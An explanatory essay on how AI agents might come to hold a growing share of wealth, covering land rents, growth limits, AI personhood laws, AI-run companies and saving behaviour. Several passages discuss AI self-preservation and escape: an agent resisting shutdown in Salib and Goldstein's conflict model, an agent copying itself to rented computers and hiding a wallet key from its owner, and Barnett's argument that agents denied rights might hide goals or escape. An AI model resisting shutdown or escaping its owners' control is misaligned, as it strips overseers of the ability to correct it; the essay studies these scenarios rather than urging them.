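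If people and AI agents devote the same fraction of their wealth to using land, people's share of the land equals their share of wealth, h. In the main example, h falls from 99 per cent to 1 per cent over 230 years. Human wealth grows about 970,000 times in that period, but the land people use shrinks to about a hundredth of what they had. Total wealth grows nearly 100 million times. If the value of land stays the same fraction of total wealth, the price of an acre rises by the same factor, far faster than human wealth.

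This is close to the worst case, because it assumes that agents want land as much as people do. If people own a tenth of all wealth, but agents devote a tenth as large a fraction of their wealth to land as people do, people still use about half the land. The agents may not care about beaches. They would compete for farmland if it were a good place for solar panels, and they would compete for electricity almost anywhere.

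People who already own land can also decline to sell. A family that lives in its own house and eats from its own farm doesn't have to outbid anyone, and a rise in land prices makes it richer on paper. Tenants don't have this protection, and owners may lose it if a tax on the land's value rises faster than their income. In Korinek's model of people and machines competing for a fixed resource, the outcome depends on who owns the resource. If people own all of it, they collect all the rent, and the machines, which Korinek describes as "emancipated but broke", earn just enough to maintain themselves. If the machines own all of it, the positions are reversed.

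Most homeowners have less wealth in scarce land than they might think. Trammell and Patel note that the median American house costs about $411,000, enough to buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Most of the house's value comes from the building and from being near other people, and automation may make both less valuable. A very rich buyer might bid up the price of the world's finest beach but wouldn't want an ordinary house in Kansas City. A homeowner there still has a place to live, but she can't count on rising land prices to pay for food.

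How much the prices of scarce things rise also depends on what people do with the money they save on machine-made goods. Suppose a household spends $50,000 a year on machine-made goods and $50,000 on everything else, and then the price of machine-made goods halves. If the household buys the same quantity, it saves $25,000 and can use some of that to bid for land. If it buys three times as much, it spends $75,000 on them and has less left for land. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, generalizes this into a rule that automation raises the total rent on scarce goods only when it lowers real spending on automated ones.

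Song used AI tools extensively in the research and writing, and according to the paper, its proofs still need a final check by hand. The rule is simple accounting if people divide the rest of their money between scarce goods and other things in fixed proportions. But the model includes only buyers who want the scarce good for their own use. Agents that needed land for factories would add to demand for it even if spending on automated goods rose.

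The same model shows how much owning the scarce asset helps. The share of the scarce good that a group uses is a weighted average of its share of the scarce asset and its share of all other purchasing power. The weight on the first is the fraction of spending on everything except automated goods that goes to the scarce good. Say people own 60 per cent of the land but have only 10 per cent of other purchasing power. If half of that spending goes to land, people use 35 per cent of the land. If only 5 per cent does, they use 12.5 per cent, because the land they own brings in little rent. People could keep the full 60 per cent by refusing to give up any of their land, but the model assumes they would rather trade some of it for other things.

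Natural resources currently earn a small part of world income. Trammell and Patel put it at 5 per cent, a figure that comes from *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size* (Eden and Kuruc, 2024), which counts fossil fuels, minerals, timber, cropland and pasture. Eden and Kuruc find that the share has stayed below 5 per cent with no trend for half a century, even though the human population doubled. So far, better technology and more equipment have largely made up for having less land and ore per person. Including urban land, which Eden and Kuruc leave out, would make the share much higher.

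They infer from this record that the resource share won't grow much, which assumes that the future population will stay close to its past range. That assumption is reasonable for humans, but a population of machines could grow many thousandfold.

Natural resources may earn a small share of income today but a large one later if machines are poor substitutes for them. Suppose the elasticity of substitution between the two is one half, meaning that a 1 per cent change in their relative price changes the proportions in which producers use them by half a per cent. If resources start with 5 per cent of income, their share rises to half once there are 19 times as many machines for the same amount of resources, and to 98 per cent once there are a thousand times as many. When the resource share reaches half, the return on machines before depreciation is little more than a quarter of its original level.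 Technology that gets more output from each acre or kilowatt delays these changes, but only while it keeps improving.

Rank is scarce in a different way, because technology cannot put everyone in the top tenth. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that people will care more about status once they have met many of their other needs, and will pay extra for proof that a human helped make something. If people compare themselves only with one another, the growth of AI-held wealth does not affect their rank. Rank would still be hard to change. In Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Scott Alexander discusses a future in which AI does all the work and gives everyone about equally good investment advice. Everyone's capital then grows at the same rate, and nobody can rise through a career or by founding a company.

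### When growth slows

Growth at a constant rate eventually runs into physical limits. Barnett calculates that productivity growth of 1 per cent a year would multiply productivity by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) suggest in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* that AI could raise the growth of electricity demand from 3 to 15 per cent a year, though they do not establish that it will. If the limit were 10,000 times today's energy use, energy use would reach it in about 310 years at 3 per cent annual growth and about 66 years at 15 per cent.

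Expansion into space raises the limit but doesn't restore exponential growth. A civilisation can't spread faster than light, and if it spreads in all directions at a fixed speed, the volume it reaches grows with the cube of time. After a thousand years, that volume is growing by only 0.3 per cent a year.

Total wealth grows at the rate of return minus the average fraction of wealth that all owners, both people and AI agents, spend. If growth slows to zero, the return equals that average spending rate, and an owner who spends a larger fraction than average loses wealth as well as share. While total wealth is still growing, people can lose share without losing wealth. Once it stops growing, any further fall in the human share reduces human wealth by the same proportion.

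When the return falls, the effect on people's wealth depends on their spending habits. Suppose the return falls from 10 per cent to 3. If people keep spending 4 per cent of their wealth a year, their wealth shrinks by 1 per cent a year and halves in about 70 years. If they instead keep spending 40 per cent of their returns, their spending falls to 1.2 per cent of their wealth, and the wealth keeps growing. Both habits reduce people's share of wealth equally fast while the return is 10 per cent, but the second is safer when the return falls.

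A lower return also raises the threshold m/r. Suppose a household needs $40,000 a year and starts with $450,000 at a return of 10 per cent. This is just above the $400,000 threshold, and after 30 years the household has about $1.4 million. If the return then falls to 2 per cent, the threshold rises to $2 million, and the household runs out of money after about 60 more years. If it had started with $500,000, it would have had about $2.4 million when the return fell, enough to stay above the new threshold.

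### Does a share matter apart from what it buys?

Mowshowitz thinks that absolute consumption matters most. He would gladly accept other people owning galaxies if he had a thousand times his present wealth and he and his family didn't age. Alexander takes a similar view in Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, which makes fun of well-off people in Silicon Valley who are afraid of joining a "permanent underclass". Even if a few oligarchs own nearly everything, he writes, some of them have pledged to give part of their wealth away, so the worst case is owning a moon in one of their galaxies. The real worst case could be worse, because he assumes that the pledges will be kept and that the recipients will include everyone.

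In a follow-up, Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 415*, Alexander granted that "pride might matter", since some people, however rich, might resent a neighbour whose moon will always be 20 per cent bigger. Patel objects on grounds of fairness. According to Mowshowitz, Patel thinks it would be hard to justify letting a Google founder's heirs own galaxies, even if everyone else could have an income of $10 million a year. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* (2026) rejects the idea that a wonderful future would make a permanent underclass acceptable, even if its members were rich by today's standards. It also disputes that such an underclass is inevitable, since the wealthy could buy up other people's claims to space only if the law made those claims tradable.

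Owning a share of the world's wealth also gives people a share in deciding how its resources are used. Econlib (2016) quotes a reply in which Hanson said that many people at his talks minded that humans would no longer be at the centre of events, even when they understood that humans might for a while own most of the new economy and decide how to use its spare resources. Caplan thought the worry was silly and asked whether anyone should pity the majority shareholders of General Motors because they don't assemble the cars themselves.

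His comparison works while people own most of the economy. A shareholder with 1 per cent of General Motors still collects her dividends, but she can't decide what the company builds. She may not mind if she wants only a good life for her family. But if she wants half the Earth to stay wild, or has views about how anyone should use the rest of the galaxy, even a large income won't be enough if other owners have a thousand times as much and want something else.

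Mowshowitz himself accepts one argument for caring about shares, which is that enough wealth soon becomes political power. People with a small share might then lose control of the laws that protect their property, and so lose the income that made the small share tolerable.

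## Could AI agents come to own wealth of their own?

As of late 2026, an AI agent in the United States cannot own anything. Only a legal person, an entity with its own legal rights and duties, can hold property or make a binding contract. Humans and companies are legal persons, but AI systems are not, as AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) explains. An agent can place orders and move money for a person or company, but whatever it buys belongs to that person or company.

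AI agents could still come to hold wealth in several ways. Legislators could let agents own property and keep wages. Agents could run companies that retain their profits and have no human owner. Or agents could control assets so firmly that their legal owners can't get them back.

### Laws against AI personhood

So far, American legislators have mostly tried to rule out AI ownership. Since 2022, lawmakers in 12 states have introduced bills that deny AI systems legal personhood, consciousness or both. Four states have enacted bans on personhood: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in 2026. In Idaho, AI was almost an afterthought in a debate mainly about rights for animals and the environment.

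Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids government entities from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI, plants, land or the weather. The code's definition of personhood includes the rights of "a person other than an individual", so an AI can't get the more limited status of a company either. Tennessee law excludes AI, software, computer hardware and any type of machine from the meaning of "person", according to the bill-tracking service FastDemocracy.

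Other states may follow. *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) reports that Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed its bill 94 to 2 in March 2026. A more detailed Ohio bill would bar AI systems from owning property, leading a business or bearing liability for harm, according to Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025).

*Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, which summarises a study of the bills, lists religious belief, human accountability and child safety, rather than wealth, as the sponsors' main motives. Cody Maynard, who sponsored the Oklahoma bill, wants to stop companies from blaming an AI for a car crash. He said that AI should have no more rights than a hammer, according to Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026). AI Frontiers does warn that an AI could use property and contract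 rights to gather wealth or political power at everyone else's expense, but adds that a powerful enough AI might do so without any legal status.

The bans change little for now, because AI systems already had no rights. According to AI Frontiers, their main effect is to stop judges from recognising AI personhood. A later legislature could repeal the bans, and some politicians have considered granting AI systems legal status instead. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested a category of "electronic persons" that would be liable for harm, but the European Union has not created one.

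### Companies without human owners

A company is already a legal person. The four states' bans do not address whether AI agents may run one, but other laws sometimes do. For example, Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires company directors to be human.

Delaware is considering a law that would give an AI agent its own legal entity, called an AIC, through which it could sign contracts, own property and be sued (Stan, 2026, *Delaware AIC*). The first AICs would operate in a regulatory sandbox, a trial under official supervision. An AIC would need only one human, according to Cawley (2026) in *This US state wants to let AI set up and run an entire business*. The law was still a proposal on 19 November 2026, when Quinn (2026) described it in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*.

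The effect on the human share would depend on who owned the AIC itself. If a person owned it, its property would add to human wealth, however little that person did.

A bill that Argentina's President Javier Milei announced in June 2026 would come closer to AI ownership by creating "non-human corporations" run by AI agents or robots. Existing Argentine law does not provide for companies without people behind them, according to El Cronista's *Empresas sin humanos en Argentina*. The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026) reports that these corporations could hold assets and sign contracts without shareholders, but a human would be responsible for their debts. A human administrator would also have to oversee operations, according to CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans*. Lawyers told CNA that the bill was less revolutionary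 than Milei's announcement suggested.

A company with no shareholders could fit the scenario closely. The company would own its profits and nobody would own the company, so reinvesting the profits would add nothing to human wealth. Whether the AI ultimately controlled that wealth would depend on the human administrator's powers. It would if she only signed papers and paid the debts, but not if she could replace the AI and redirect the money.

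Wealth without individual owners is already common. The Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark controls a large drug company and has no shareholders. Its human board decides how to use the money, so it makes sense to count that wealth as human. That reasoning would not apply to a foundation run by an AI that no human board could overrule.

Trusts raise the same issue. A trustee holds property for the benefit of someone else or, in some places, for a purpose such as the care of a pet. The trustee must be a legal person, but it can be a company, and an AI could make that company's decisions. A human beneficiary can go to court if the trustee withholds her money. A trust that serves only a purpose has no beneficiary to do this, so its terms can be enforced only if someone else has the power to enforce them.

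Shareholders who neglect their shares still own them, so neglect alone does not give AI agents wealth of their own. If a shareholder dies with no will and no relatives, her shares normally pass to the state.

### The A-corp

*How to Count AIs* proposes the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a type of company designed for AI managers. The proposal starts from the problem that courts can't penalise an AI they can't identify. Copies of an AI might work together for a few minutes and then vanish, and a fine would have no effect on copies that no longer existed.

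An A-corp would be a legal person with its own property and a secure digital certificate. The law would attribute an action to the A-corp only if the action carried that certificate. The human owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could then pass limited permissions to other AIs.

Property would hold the A-corp together. An agent needs money, energy and above all computing power to achieve almost any goal, so the AI manager would have reason to share control only with AIs that shared its goals. A-corps with careless managers would waste their resources, run out of computing power and disappear. The survivors should behave like single agents with stable goals, and the threat of losing property in a lawsuit should give them a reason to obey the law.

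By law, identifiable humans would have to own every A-corp. The human share of wealth would therefore not fall, however fast A-corps grew, as long as the owners could collect their money. But collecting it might become difficult, because an A-corp would tend to pursue its managers' goals, and every dividend would leave them fewer resources for those goals. Shareholders have the same conflict with human managers today, but they can vote those managers out. The owner of an A-corp would need an equally reliable way to take back the certificate.

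### Control without ownership

An agent can control money it does not own. This is easiest with cryptocurrency, because anyone who has the secret key to a wallet can spend what is in it. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot created by Andy Ayrey that posted on social media. The chatbot later promoted a joke cryptocurrency, and its wallet soon held coins worth more than $1 million. But Truth Terminal was not a legal person, so only Ayrey or another person or organisation could own the coins.

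A fortune like this would become AI-held wealth if no person could get the money back, whatever the law said about ownership. For example, an agent might copy itself to rented computers and hide the key from its former owner. It would then have trouble investing the money, because it couldn't sue a customer who refused to pay, and banks check the identity of account holders. It could pay a person to hold assets on its behalf, but that person might keep them. Its wealth would probably grow more slowly than that of an agent with legal rights.

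### Would property rights for AI make people safer?

Some writers want to give AI agents property rights to keep people safe. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, consider AI systems that outperform people at most work and are at least somewhat misaligned, meaning they pursue goals people don't want. Under present law, such a system belongs to the company that made it. If its goals overlap with the company's by 40 per cent, the company will want to replace it with a system whose goals overlap by 80 per cent. The AI can't achieve its goals after it is shut down, so it has a reason to resist. Its resistance gives the company, and eventually the government, a stronger reason to shut it down.

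Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, even though both would be better off at peace. The payoffs below are a simple illustration, with the payoff to people listed first in each pair and the payoff to the AIs second.

| | AIs stay peaceful | AIs attack |
|---|---|---|
| **People stay peaceful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
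| **People attack** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AIs stay peaceful, people get 4 by attacking and 3 by staying peaceful. If the AIs attack, people get 1 by attacking and 0 by staying peaceful. The AIs face the same payoffs, so both sides attack and each gets 1 instead of the 3 they would get if both stayed peaceful.

Salib and Goldstein argue that legal penalties would not help much, because an AI that already expects people to switch it off has little more to lose. People couldn't credibly promise to keep honouring a right not to be switched off as AIs grew more capable, and such a right would help the AIs only at people's expense. A peace treaty wouldn't work either, because after a serious breach nobody would be left to sue.

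Ordinary contracts avoid these problems because each one is small and both sides gain from it. People might promise an AI some computing power in return for a cure for a cancer. Salib and Goldstein point out in an earlier version of the article that contract rights would be worthless without property rights, because the AI gains only if it can keep what it receives. They would also give AIs the right to sue over harm. Companies already have all these rights.

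In the illustration, suppose that trade is worth an extra V to each side and ends if either side attacks. Mutual peace then gives each side 3 + V. If V is 10, an AI that expects people to stay peaceful gets 13 by keeping the peace and only 4 by attacking. Peace is now stable once both sides expect it, but a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. With these payoffs, a side does better by keeping the peace if it thinks the other has more than a 1/V chance of doing the same. That threshold is 10 per cent when V is 10 and 50 per cent when V is 2. If V is less than 1, attacking is always better and the prisoner's dilemma returns.

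The AIs must therefore gain enough from trading with people. Salib and Goldstein expect people to remain better than AIs at some valuable activities for a while. After that, their argument relies on comparative advantage. Suppose an AI could do a task in six minutes, but could earn $100 in that time by doing drug research. It would gain by paying a person $50 to do the task. This works only while computing power is scarce. If running another copy of the AI cost $1 an hour, that copy could do the task for ten cents, and the AI would have no reason to pay a person $50.

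The argument is thus weakest under full automation, which is also when the human share can fall towards zero. People would still have land, energy and machines to trade. But an AI that could win a conflict could simply take these, so they would give it less reason to keep the peace than work that it needed people to do. (A separate argument, that AI owners would uphold property law because they need it to deal with one another, does not depend on human labour.)

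Property rights would also make dilution possible, because an AI could invest what it earned instead of using it up on its own goals.

Barnett has made a similar case for giving AI agents their freedom. He expects agents with their own goals to appear before any could seize power, while people can still alter them or shut them down. An agent with no legal way to pursue its goals would have reason to hide them or try to escape. Barnett imagines an AI of roughly human ability that wants only to make paper clips. If it could own property, it would do better to earn money and buy paper clips openly than to commit theft or fraud, which might get it shut down. He would let such agents own themselves and make contracts, though he would keep some controls on them. He also thinks it is arbitrary to favour human preferences over those of equally sophisticated agents.

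One critic replied that whatever the law forbids, some agents will gain by secretly doing it. The paper-clip maker would get more paper clips if it could own property, but it might get even more if it also started a pandemic that removed people in its way. The critic argued that if engineers could make AIs with no wish to start pandemics, they could presumably make AIs with no wish to own property. Barnett answered that people with different preferences usually live in peace because their institutions make crime a poor strategy. The critic thought this peace depends heavily on people's strong desire to fit in, which AIs might not share.

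Barnett also argues that people would lose little by giving AIs freedom if the AIs turned out to share human goals, because the AIs could give their income to people. If they gave away all of it, the human share of wealth would rise. Agents with other goals would keep their income, and Barnett's proposal is meant to improve the behaviour of those agents.

### Could agents save anything from their wages?

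Even with full legal rights, an agent that lived on wages could build up wealth only if it earned more than it cost to run. Tom Davidson, who has written about how people might gradually lose influence to AI, thinks competition could prevent this. Suppose an agent costs $10,000 a year to run and earns $15,000. It is then profitable to make more chips and run more agents, which compete for work until the wage falls close to $10,000. The agents spend nearly all their wages on computing power, and the money goes to whoever owns the chips. If people own them, AI wages add little to AI-held wealth. Davidson adds that if wages stayed above running costs, governments could tax away more than half of that income and give it to people.

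One reader objected that the same reasoning would imply that monkeys have nothing to fear from humans, because humans would multiply until they earned only enough to survive. The other side replied that the human economy doesn't provide monkeys with goods, whereas an AI economy would still serve people if people had all the spare income. The reader then compared agents to companies. Competition pushes a company's revenue towards its costs, but some companies still earn more than they spend, invest the difference and gain lasting advantages from their size or network of users. The other side conceded that AI wages probably wouldn't fall all the way to running costs, but thought they might come close.

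Even if only a few agents earned more than they cost to run, their savings could start to dilute the human share of wealth. Suppose a million agents each cost $10,000 a year to run, and one in a thousand has $1,000 left over each year. Together, these thousand agents save $1 million a year, about 0.01 per cent of what all the agents earn. If they reinvest everything at 10 per cent, they have about $1.5 billion after 50 years and $220 billion after 100. Low wages would therefore delay the fall in the human share, perhaps by a century or more, but would not prevent it unless new competitors kept taking away the surplus.

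The effect of a tax depends on whether it covers investment returns as well as wages. In the main example, the return is 10 per cent and people spend 4 per cent of their wealth a year. A tax of half the agents' surplus wages would halve their savings and delay the point of equal wealth by about 17 years. If the government also took half of the agents' investment returns, their wealth would grow at about 5 per cent a year once wages were a small part of their income. People's wealth would grow at 6 per cent or more, so the human share would rise.

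The reader doubted that governments could collect such a tax, because many machines could join one legal organisation and blur the difference between consumption, trade, employment and investment. If the organisation bought an agent more computing power, for example, the purchase could be pay, a business expense or something the agent enjoyed. Davidson's defender agreed that agents might use this to avoid tax and direct the economy towards what they wanted, but still thought taxation was a good solution.

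### If AI systems remain property

If AI systems remain property, their wages above running costs belong to their owners, as do any profits the systems reinvest. As long as the owners are people and keep control, the human share of wealth stays at 100 per cent, even if AIs do all the work and make all the investment decisions.

The share equation then applies to two groups of people, with the difference between their spending rates in place of c. If one group starts with 99 per cent of all wealth and spends 4 per cent of its wealth a year, while the other spends 1 per cent, the two groups have equal wealth after about 153 years. The thriftier group eventually owns nearly everything, the outcome Trammell and Patel expect.

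A household that spends 4 per cent of its wealth falls behind a thrifty family just as fast as it would fall behind an AI agent that spends as little as that family. Unlike an AI agent with a fixed goal, though, the thrifty family may not stay thrifty. Its heirs might spend more, give money to charity or marry people who have less.

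## Would people save less and earn less than AI agents?

People lose share to AI agents if they spend a larger fraction of their wealth, earn a lower return on it, or both. Economists have measured people's saving and returns, but nobody has measured those of AI agents that own wealth, so claims about the agents rest on theory and a few experiments with language models.

### How much do people save?

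Rich people save a larger part of their income than others do. *Capital in the 22nd Century* relies for this claim on work by Dynan, Skinner and Zeldes and by Saez and Zucman. Dynan and her colleagues used three American surveys, mostly from the 1980s. The survey with the best coverage of the rich recorded the wealth of the same households in 1983 and 1989. Among 728 households headed by someone aged 30 to 59, the typical household in the poorest fifth by income added about 1 per cent of its income to its wealth each year. The figure was 24 per cent in the richest fifth and 51 per cent in the top 1 per cent.

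Some of these households may have had high incomes only briefly. A shopkeeper who has one very good year will probably save much of the money, even if she isn't usually thrifty. Dynan and her colleagues therefore also sorted households by signs of lasting income, such as education, and found much the same pattern. In the same survey, households headed by someone who hadn't finished high school saved about 6 per cent of their income, while those headed by a college graduate saved 32 per cent. The pattern remained when they left out people who ran businesses. Households with children saved no more than others, so wanting to leave them money is probably not the main reason the rich save so much.

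Carroll (2000), in *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?*, concluded that people must want wealth for more than what they or their heirs will buy with it. He thought the simplest explanation was that the richest households value wealth for its own sake or for the power and status it brings. Standard models do not easily explain their behaviour, because households in these models save partly to protect themselves against bad luck, and a very rich household no longer needs that protection. *A Theory of the Saving Rate of the Rich* (2020) proves that the very rich run down their wealth in such models, and suggests that differences in patience or returns might explain why real ones don't. More recent evidence, cited in *A Theory of Saving under Risk Preference Dynamics* (2025), shows that the wealthiest 1 per cent save at far higher rates than the typical household.

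Saez and Zucman calculated "synthetic" saving rates, which treat each layer of the wealth distribution as one person who never dies. If the average wealth of the top 1 per cent rises from $10 million to $11 million in a year, this method counts $1 million as saving. *Uncovering the Dynamics of the Wealth Distribution* (2022) points out that the result mixes saving with people's movement between layers. When a successful founder replaces a spendthrift heir in the top 1 per cent, average wealth there rises even though neither has become thriftier.

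The human share depends on whether the same families stay thrifty. An earlier example assumed that they do. Half of human wealth belonged to people who spent 1 per cent of their wealth a year and half to people who spent 7 per cent, and AI agents took about 390 years to catch up. If instead all wealth passes to heirs every 30 years, and heirs' spending habits are unrelated to their parents', half of human wealth goes to big spenders in each generation and the agents catch up in about 165 years.

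The surveys also measure saving out of all income, including wages, whereas the share equation uses spending as a fraction of wealth. A couple who earn $200,000 a year, save a quarter of it and own $500,000 would look thrifty in a survey, but they spend $150,000 a year, or 30 per cent of their wealth. If their wages stopped and their wealth earned 10 per cent a year, they would have to cut their spending by two thirds to avoid getting poorer.

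Institutions that live on their wealth often follow explicit spending rules. Many American university endowments pay out 4 or 5 per cent of their average value over the past few years, close to the legal minimum for foundations. Norway's government aims over time to spend no more than the expected real return on its oil fund, which it puts at 3 per cent. Because Norway spends its returns while the endowments spend a fraction of their wealth, very high returns would make the Norwegian fund's share of world wealth fall faster, but not the endowments' share.

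### Would very high returns make people save more?

Nobody has lived through decades of returns of 50 or 100 per cent across a whole economy, so the evidence is indirect. One clue is what people do when their assets rise in price. In another of the surveys Dynan and her colleagues used, the fifth of households with the highest incomes added about 19 per cent of their income to their wealth each year. They deliberately saved only about 14 per cent of their income, and the rest of the increase came mostly from gains on assets they had kept. If high returns arrive as rising share prices, owners have to sell shares to spend the gains, and many may not bother.

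People's spending may also fail to keep up with their wealth. Suppose the return is 10 per cent and people start by spending 4 per cent of their wealth, but then raise their spending by only 3 per cent a year. Their wealth grows faster than that, so the fraction they spend drifts towards zero. If spending grows at rate u, and c is the fraction of wealth that people spend at the start, the ratio of human to AI-held wealth settles at

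1 − c/(r − u)

times its starting value, provided that c is smaller than r − u. Here that is about 43 per cent. People who started with 99 per cent of all wealth would therefore keep almost 98 per cent indefinitely, even if the agents spent nothing.

The human share thus falls to zero only if people's spending eventually grows about as fast as their wealth. If spending lagged behind forever, people would accumulate wealth that nobody ever used. Carroll's explanation makes this more plausible, because someone who values wealth for its own sake has a reason never to spend it. But generations of heirs, charities and governments would also have to leave the wealth unspent, and some of them would surely find uses for it.

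### Saving to claim the machines' labour

People may also save more before full automation, in order to own as much as possible when it comes. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models households that expect AI to take over all human work at an unknown date. The wages that people used to earn then go to whoever controls the AIs. The total amount of AI labour is fixed, and a household's portion depends on its wealth when AI arrives. If everyone else has average wealth, a household receives

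(k/K)^λ

times the average amount of AI labour, where k is its capital and K is the average household's capital. The parameter λ (lambda) sets how much wealth matters. At λ = 0, everyone gets the same amount. A household that is 10 per cent richer than average gets 10 per cent more at λ = 1 and 21 per cent more at λ = 2.

Capital now brings an ordinary return plus a larger claim on future AI labour. At λ = 1, households initially save about 80 per cent of the economy's output. But they all start out the same and save the same amount, so none gains on the others, and Maresca compares the race to a prisoner's dilemma that leaves everyone worse off. One-year interest rates rise from about 3 per cent to between 10 and 16 per cent, depending on which of two forecasts of AI's arrival people believe. Lenders demand these rates because money they have lent out doesn't count towards their claim on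 AI labour.

At λ = 0 there is no race, and people save less because they expect to be much richer later. For the first 5 to 12 years they consume more than the economy produces, running down its capital. Expecting high growth can therefore raise or lower saving, depending on whether people think they must own capital to benefit from that growth.

Maresca calls the 80 per cent figure extreme and expects real households to respond less. The model also gives every household the beliefs of people who follow AI closely, which most people don't share.

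Such a race would delay the fall in the human share but would not stop it. If people doubled their wealth before full automation and the agents' starting wealth stayed the same, the two groups would reach equal wealth about 17 years later in the main example. In the model, the extra reason to save disappears once AI has arrived and its labour has been divided up. That reason would never arise if AI agents kept their own earnings, because capital would then give people no claim on the agents' labour.

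### Why would AI agents reinvest?

An agent might reinvest because someone gave it the goal of increasing the value of a portfolio. A company that gives an agent this goal gives it no reason to spend money on anything else. If the agent later came to own the portfolio and kept the same goal, it would go on reinvesting.

Even an agent that wants to buy something might wait a long time before spending. Suppose it wants as many paper clips as possible and doesn't care when they appear. At a return of 10 per cent, a dollar invested for 50 years buys about 117 times as many paper clips as a dollar spent now, so the agent would do best to reinvest until growth slowed or something threatened its property.

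An agent that might lose its wealth to such threats has a reason to spend it sooner. Suppose an agent sees a 5 per cent chance each year of losing everything. If every doubling of its spending adds the same amount of satisfaction, as in the simplest textbook case, it will spend 5 per cent of its wealth a year even if it has no other reason to spend early. People who spend 4 per cent and face no such threat would then gain a larger share of wealth. The paper-clip agent values the millionth clip as much as the first, so it would still reinvest everything as long as the return stayed above 5 per cent.

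Competition could also increase the share of AI-held wealth owned by agents that reinvest, whatever most agents wanted. If agents that spend nothing start with 1 per cent of that wealth and the rest spend 6 per cent of theirs each year, the agents that spend nothing own half after about 77 years. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, applies this reasoning to companies. Companies grow mainly by keeping their earnings, so those that pay out less to households should outgrow the others. Pueyo expects that companies with no effective owners, or companies owned by other companies, would probably outcompete the rest.

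This reasoning explains why companies that pay no dividends might outgrow others, but not why ownerless ones would. A company with human shareholders grows just as fast if it keeps all its profit, and it can also raise money by selling new shares, which an ownerless company can't do. The ownerless company pulls ahead only if its rival's shareholders want cash to spend.

Only spending that earns nothing puts an owner at a competitive disadvantage. Electricity and replacement chips don't, because an agent needs them to earn its return, which makes them business costs. Before full automation, food is partly a business cost for people, because hungry workers produce less. Under full automation, food no longer helps anyone earn a return, so all spending on it counts as consumption.

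### What do experiments on language models show?

Researchers have given language models a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure patience. Each of its 27 questions offers a smaller sum of money now or a larger one later. They use the answers to estimate k, where a payment of A dollars after D days is worth A/(1 + kD) dollars today. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports a k of 0.0016 for both Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.013 for a human comparison group. At these rates, $100 due in 30 days is worth about $95 today based on the models' answers and $72 based on the people's.

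The models look more patient than people, but these numbers cannot predict how much anyone would save. By the same formula, $100 due in a year is worth $63 today at the models' k and about $17 at the people's. Nobody with either k would save money at a return of 10 per cent, yet many people save at lower returns. The prompt also affects k, which rose by about 60 per cent when the researchers told Qwen, a family of openly available models, to answer as a heroin user.

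Experiments have given conflicting results on whether models have consistent time preferences. *EconEvals* (2025) asked 16 models to choose between $100 now and various larger sums later, repeating each question 20 times. All but one behaved much as if they applied a single interest rate, and newer models tended to be more consistent. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) varied both the delay and the reward, and most models' choices did not fit consistent discounting. The different designs may explain part of the conflict, because a model can switch from $100 now to the later payment at a clear point as the later sum rises, yet respond erratically when the delay changes.

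Another difficulty is that models may imitate people. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a chatbot explained its answer to such a question by saying that it had no use for money and had estimated how impatient people usually are. A model's account of its own reasoning may be wrong, but a model trained on human writing can give a typical human answer without having that preference.

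These experiments are more informative about AI advisers than about AI owners. EconEvals, for example, told each model that it was choosing for a user. To learn how AI owners would behave, researchers would have to let agents spend a budget on their own goals for months and measure how much they invested.

### Why might people earn lower returns?

Suppose that people's return is lower than the agents' return, r, by an amount d. Human wealth then grows at r − d − c and AI-held wealth at r, so the share equation becomes

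dh/dt = −(c + d) × h(1 − h).

If agents earn returns 2 percentage points higher than people do, the human share falls as fast as if people spent another 2 per cent of their wealth each year, but people get nothing in exchange. In the main example, the agents catch up after 115 years if returns are equal, 92 years if theirs are 1 percentage point higher and 57 years if theirs are 4 points higher. If people earned 1 point more than the agents, catching up would take 153 years.

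Millidge argues that people would probably fall behind in this way even if they owned everything at the start and nobody broke the law. One reason is that the most profitable kind of capital changes over time. Aristocrats owned most of the land when industrialisation began, but the highest returns came from factories, and newcomers built many of those. Advanced AI might likewise create new kinds of capital that earn far more than today's companies, and existing owners could be slow to invest in them.

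People might try to avoid this by investing in the whole economy, but Millidge answers that no fund really covers it. When the economy changes rapidly, most growth comes from new companies, whereas funds mainly hold established ones. Some new companies barely need investors, because the profit from the first factory pays for the second. If AI agents founded such companies, people might never get a chance to buy shares in them.

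Human owners would also lose some of the gains from trade. If a human-owned data centre rents out computing power for $100 an hour, an AI agent with a use for it worth $300 an hour keeps the other $200. To capture all of that, the owner would have to know what the computing power was worth to each customer and charge each a different price. Feudal landlords came close, because they knew roughly what each field would yield. Owners can't do the same with a new technology whose uses they don't yet understand, even if they act together as a monopoly.

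Millidge's final reason is that managers know much more than shareholders about what happens inside a company. He expects this gap to grow when AI systems run companies faster than people can follow. People might therefore lose control of their companies well before they lost their share of the wealth.

### Is a 1 per cent leak enough?

Millidge claims that even if existing owners kept 99 per cent of the value and only 1 per cent went to newcomers, the owners' share would shrink geometrically, because newcomers reinvest what they gain. If people lose 1 per cent of their share in each round, their share halves after 69 rounds. The claim is hard to judge because he doesn't define a round. Halving would take 69 years at one round a year, but more than 1,700 years at one round per 25-year generation.

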